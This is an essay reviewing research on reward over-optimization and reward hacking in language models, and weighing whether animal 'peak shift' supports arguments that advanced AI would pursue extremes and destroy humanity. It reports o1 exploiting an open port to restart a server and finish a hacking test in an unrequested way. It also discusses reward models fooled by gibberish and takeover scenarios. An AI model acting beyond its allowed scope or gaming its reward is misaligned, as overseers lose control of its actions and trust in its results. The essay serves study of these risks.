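Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimization systematically in 2022. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Gao and his colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model for the scores those models gave. Because the gold model defined true quality, they could measure quality exactly at every stage.

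They measured optimization by how far the language model's answers had moved from its original ones. This measure, called KL divergence, is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model gives more answers that were once rare. The gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the amount of preference data affects the peak. They proved that in a simplified setting the possible gain in true quality grows roughly as:

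√(the smaller of K and log M)

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization cannot achieve much, because the data don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

They checked this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the learned models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each request. The best gold score each reward model achieved closely followed the predicted curve. Progress along that curve is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The experiments did not test the prediction with human judges.

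Image generators can show the same rise and fall. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *ROCM* (2025) reports that as this penalty was weakened, people's actual preference for the pictures rose and then declined.

These over-optimization curves plot how good the outputs really are as optimization increases, while the learner's own response, the learned score, keeps rising. They therefore differ from Hanson's curve, which plots how strongly the pigeons responded to each colour, even though they look like the bounded shift he found.

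An imperfect reward model does not always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks outputs perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can keep rising as optimization continues, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of output that optimization makes more common.

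### Why an optimized output may be extreme

Over-optimization alone is therefore not evidence of anything like peak shift. An extreme output can get a high score for at least three reasons, and only one of them, extrapolation along a learned feature, closely resembles what happens in animals. The rule 2x in the earlier example extrapolates in this way when it gives its highest score to an answer with ten examples. Researchers can detect this extrapolation without any optimization by editing the feature in steps and recording the score, as in the studies of faces and guidance.

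Choosing the highest-scoring answer can also favour random error. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is their sum. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 answers has a score of 2.2 and a true quality of 1.1. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. In both cases, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error, although the reward model has not exaggerated any feature.

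Aouad and colleagues found that reward optimization behaves much like this kind of selection among noisy candidates. In the example, though, true quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, so such random error explains why the chosen answer is worse than expected, but not why quality eventually falls. Quality falls only if errors are especially large, or especially favourable, among unusual outputs.

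A second reward model with independent errors would help to tell the two causes apart. If the winner's advantage came from random error, much of it should disappear when the second model scores the same answer, whereas an advantage from a shared preference for jargon would remain. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that combining the choices of several reward models made training more resistant to reward hacking. That doesn't prove the errors were random, because combining models with opposite colour biases would also cancel out those systematic errors.

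An optimizer can also find outputs unlike anything in the training data. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes nonsense text that scored above 30 on one reward model, compared with an average of 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5, a capable chatbot. The nonsense was not an exaggerated version of a good answer, and its score did not rise steadily with length. It scored about 7 when cut off at 1,792 tokens, and the score rose sharply over the last 256. A gradient along any feature that people care about would not have predicted this.

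Ordinary training probably stays closer to the differences between preferred and rejected answers. *DCRM* (2025) compared those differences with the changes that training produced in a language model. The same three features (honesty, code complexity and instruction following) showed the largest differences between answers and the largest changes after training, and they accounted for more than half of the total change. This would be expected if training moved a model from S− towards S+ and beyond. But the researchers measured the features with a reward model, so the changes may partly reflect how that model scores answers.

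### Training that drifts towards unrelated text

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An answer's score then depends on the probability that the language model gives to its text, and training increases the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. If this worked like peak shift, too much training should produce exaggerated versions of the preferred answers.

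In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2, a 2023 language model, on 5,383 lists of answers about driving, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The trained model could pick the best answer in 99.5 per cent of new lists, but when the researchers asked it to write, almost every sample degenerated into repeating the meaningless fragment "textt". Under the same kind of training, 14 of 17 language models collapsed similarly.

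The cause was a shift in the network's internal signals that was nearly the same for preferred and rejected answers. In four of the collapsing models, this shift lowered the log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by less than 3 on average. Since the loss depends only on the gap, almost nothing in training limited the shift. Adding the same shift to an untrained copy of the model made it collapse too, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

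This counts against the analogy with peak shift, because the models moved in a direction that the comparison between rejected and preferred answers barely constrained, rather than further along the line from rejected to preferred. Hanson's procedure constrained the birds more, because a bird that stopped pecking at both lights would have lost its food.

But the result depends heavily on the form of training. The version that collapsed most readily widens the gap until it reaches about 42 units of log-probability per token. Standard direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, stops at about 0.3. Models trained with standard DPO did not collapse even with three times the usual training, and another reward model scored their answers higher than the original model's about two thirds of the time.

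Two of the models trained on the driving lists collapsed into text that was still on topic, mostly repeating forms of the words "collision" and "crash". Those words may come from what distinguished the better answers from the worse ones. *ECHO* also concerns what language models write after training on pairs, so it doesn't show which answers a separate reward model would score highest.

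## Whether peak shift supports the claim that AI would want extremes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training will leave advanced AI with preferences nobody intended. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that an AI powerful enough to satisfy those preferences would destroy humanity. The book's main examples are human tastes in food, which look a lot like supernormal responses.

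AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the reasoning. Natural selection led people to seek energy-rich food indirectly, by favouring those who enjoyed the taste of sugar. Now that people control what they eat, they make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Developers also shape an AI's preferences indirectly, for example by rewarding answers that people approve of. With more power than it had in training, the AI might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

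Ice cream illustrates how hard such preferences are to predict. Aliens who knew that evolution had trained human taste buds to seek fat, sugar and salt might expect people to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would not predict ice cream. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book concludes that developers who know what they trained an AI to do still cannot reliably tell what it will want.

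An older essay by Yudkowsky comes closer to describing a peak shift. *Superstimuli*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by brook, Multicore and Ruby, quotes the essay's claim that a candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything humans evolved with. Yudkowsky calls the candy bar "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset".

### What the argument would need from peak shift

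Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to mention peak shift, and neither do their critics. Any support that Hanson's pigeons lend to their conclusion is therefore an inference, which needs four premises:

1. Training leaves an AI with a preference that is strongest for something beyond its training examples.
2. The preference keeps growing towards the extreme instead of peaking nearby.
3. The AI looks for, or makes, whatever it prefers most.
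4. The result is disastrous for people.

Animal experiments make the first premise plausible, and some small networks and reward models have behaved similarly. Whether the second holds depends on the kind of stimulus and the design of the network. Peak shift experiments provide almost no evidence about the third and fourth, because the experimenter chooses what the animal sees.

### Whether the food examples are peak shifts

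Sucralose is probably not an example of peak shift. It triggers the same taste receptors as sugar, and manufacturers can use just enough of it to match sugar's sweetness. In Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model, a stimulus that activates the receptors exactly as S+ does gets the same response, so peak shift isn't needed to explain a taste for sucralose. Unlike sugar, sucralose provides sweetness without energy, but the taste buds cannot detect this difference.

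Ice cream fits even less well, because it isn't extreme. A critic noted in an online discussion that ice cream is about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat, whereas an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat. Human ancestors had access to both honey and animal fat. The critic also cited an experiment in which the best-liked ice cream had about 15 per cent sugar and 15 per cent fat, so liking seems to peak at a moderate level and then fall.

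Yudkowsky conceded the point about ice cream but maintained that the analogy still holds in a form that is harder to explain. People ended up preferring a food that didn't exist when their tastes evolved, and the preference depends on details, such as the ice cream being frozen, that have no obvious connection to what evolution selected for. This is a reasonable defence of the book's argument, but it no longer includes the idea that people want more of whatever evolution trained them to want, which was the part that resembled peak shift.

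Neither food has an obvious S−. A preference for sweeter food could arise because sweetness is an intensity dimension, and responses often rise with intensity even without an S−.

The peacock's tail, another of the book's examples, is a better candidate, because Enquist and Arak's explanation of extravagant ornaments does involve an S−. But Kamo's team could not reproduce their result, and the book uses the tail mainly to illustrate a trait that would have been hard to foresee.

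### How far the preference would go

Hanson's pigeons preferred a colour only slightly beyond S+. An AI with a similarly bounded shift might prefer answers slightly more polite than the best ones in its training. That would be a nuisance, but the extremes that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would require an open-ended shift.

Good performance in training doesn't show which kind of shift an AI has. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. This is a reason for caution about any prediction about how an AI will generalise, including that it will want extremes.

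A bounded shift would not make a powerful AI safe, though, because an AI can want an extreme amount of something that is not itself extreme. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It uses up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turns all the other galaxies it can reach into cheesecakes made from the best one. That recipe could be moderate in sugar and fat. The harm comes from the number of cheesecakes, which has nothing to do with peak shift.

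Extremes can also result from the way an AI divides its resources. Suppose it has 100 units to spend on two things it values, in amounts a and b, and its score is 3a + 2b. It scores highest by spending all 100 units on the first. If each extra unit adds less than the one before, so that the score is 3√a + 2√b, the best division is about 69 and 31. In both cases, anything missing from the score gets nothing, however much people care about it. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a powerful AI would neglect human welfare depends on the AI caring about the wrong things and wanting as much of them as it can get, not on peak shift.

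Some unintended wants might take few resources to satisfy, but Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be dangerous even if these wants were satisfied.

### Judging and acting

A preference for an extreme has no effect unless someone or something supplies the extreme. Ringed plovers do not lay black and white eggs, so their preference for them had no effect until Koehler and Zagarus made dummies. People can invent food as well as judge it, so their tastes have changed what they eat.

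A reward model is more like the plover, because it only scores the answers it receives. A preference for exaggerated answers therefore matters only if another system writes them. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores may produce such answers, but developers can stop the training or penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The trained chatbot also need not have its own internal score that it tries to raise. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might reliably tidy a house without ever looking for a new way to do so. Grace calls such systems weak pseudo-agents and argues that customers may prefer them, because a system that relentlessly maximises a badly specified goal is hard to use safely.

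In 2022 Grace guessed that training produced something closer to this reflex machine. That guess now looks wrong for some systems. AI Frontiers describes one of the book's examples, in which testers were assessing the ability of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to break into computer systems. o1 found that one of the target servers was not running. It discovered an open port, started the server and completed the challenge in a way nobody had asked for. This is good evidence that an AI can search for new ways to reach a goal. But the testers had set the goal, so the episode doesn't show that o1 preferred anything more extreme than what it had been trained on.

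Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about systems that act, so evidence about reward models supports it only indirectly. A reward model with an open-ended preference could train an AI that acts to exaggerate. To seek extremes after training, that AI would also have to acquire the preference itself and make plans to satisfy it.

### Whether anyone could foresee the direction

Peak shift moves responses in a predictable direction, away from S−. If AI preferences worked like this, developers could predict the exaggeration from what their training rewarded and rejected, and then test for it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can make such predictions reliably, so this part of their case weakens the more an AI's wants resemble peak shift.

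Their example has turned out to be more predictable than they suggested. *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving bear fat with honey and salt to about ten people at a writing retreat. Of the six who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one liked both equally. Both foods had an average rating of 8.5 out of 10, so the aliens' prediction would have been a fairly good guide to what these people enjoyed.

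The tasters were volunteers who liked the idea enough to try it, and they were comparing a novelty with their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that the dish is not a popular treat in supermarkets. The writer accepted part of this, since the argument concerns both what people mass-produce when they have the choice and what they would enjoy if served it.

Another commenter thought that even the supermarket result was predictable with more effort, because bears are hard to farm and pure fat is hard to digest in large amounts, whereas cream mixes with water. Others answered that such explanations are much easier to find once you know about ice cream. Both sides have a point, since we can roughly predict what people will like from what evolution rewarded, but not which specific food.

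The same probably applies to AI. Peak shift predicts which way responses will shift along a feature only after someone has identified the feature, which is often hard to do with reward models.

A peak-shift version of the argument would at least be testable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory that data could refute. Data could refute a claim about peak shift if researchers trained models on reversed pairs and the preference did not reverse.

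### Grace's argument from faces

Grace also questions whether small errors in an AI's values would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single part could ruin the future. An AI with no dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI models trained on faces do not leave out noses. Grace shows eight unselected pictures from a website of computer-generated faces, all of which look ordinary, and recalls only one bad failure, a face made of neon green goo.

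In Grace's view, a person writing down human values from memory can forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory can forget the nose. A model that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and more data should shrink them further. People's values also differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than a powerful stranger.

This is a strong argument against expecting extremes from training alone. Soares replied that he would be impressed when the most face-like image possible looked human. The website's model generates typical faces, but an AI pursuing a goal searches for whatever scores highest. Searching for the image that most strongly activates a face recogniser tends to produce something strange.

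Grace's defenders responded that nobody uses face generators that way, and that a generator's most typical face is normal. But the most typical output can be very different from the best one. One critic noted that a language model's most probable essay may be one word long, which is no use to someone who wants an excellent essay.

The research on peak shift suggests why the two sides expect different results. The website's generator learned alongside a second network, which was trained to tell real photographs (S+) from the generator's pictures (S−). Whenever the generator exaggerated something, the second network learned to reject the resulting pictures as new S− examples. This has much the same effect as putting an S− on the far side of S+, which limits the shift. A recogniser whose training has stopped gets no such corrections, so a search for the input it scores highest can keep finding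 errors. Grace's example is therefore more reassuring about an AI that developers keep correcting than about one that has become too powerful to correct.

Ege Erdil raised a different objection, which is that people are nearly perfect judges of faces but much worse at judging whether a plan will turn out well. An AI trained on their judgements could learn to produce plans that look good but aren't. That could happen without peak shift, because the examples labelled as good would already include bad plans.

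### Preferences that need not be exactly right

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's view. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he grants that slightly wrong long-term goals, pursued hard enough, would produce a world nearly worthless to people. But he argues that developers don't have to build an AI with such goals and can instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

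Such refusals can tolerate more error because they apply to actions and only have to work in the dangerous situations the AI encounters. Carlsmith compares these refusals to image classifiers, which attackers can fool with pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but which are still reliable enough for many ordinary uses.

An open-ended shift might make an AI's refusals stronger. Zielinski and Jakubowska's rats reacted more to noises beyond the danger signal than to the signal itself. If an AI trained to reject small deceptions generalised similarly, it would reject large ones even more firmly. Researchers would have to test this, but it suggests that responding most to an extreme is not always dangerous.

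Carlsmith also argues that anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should count its good behaviour too. Language models learn concepts such as honesty from human writing before developers train them to be helpful. By contrast, evolution could not aim human motives at genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. *Foom & Doom 2* agrees that learning from human text is safer than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but warns that many of the reasons to be reassured by language models are weakening.

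Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power. An AI with even a few long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. The stranger its motives, the harder it is for people to predict when that will happen.
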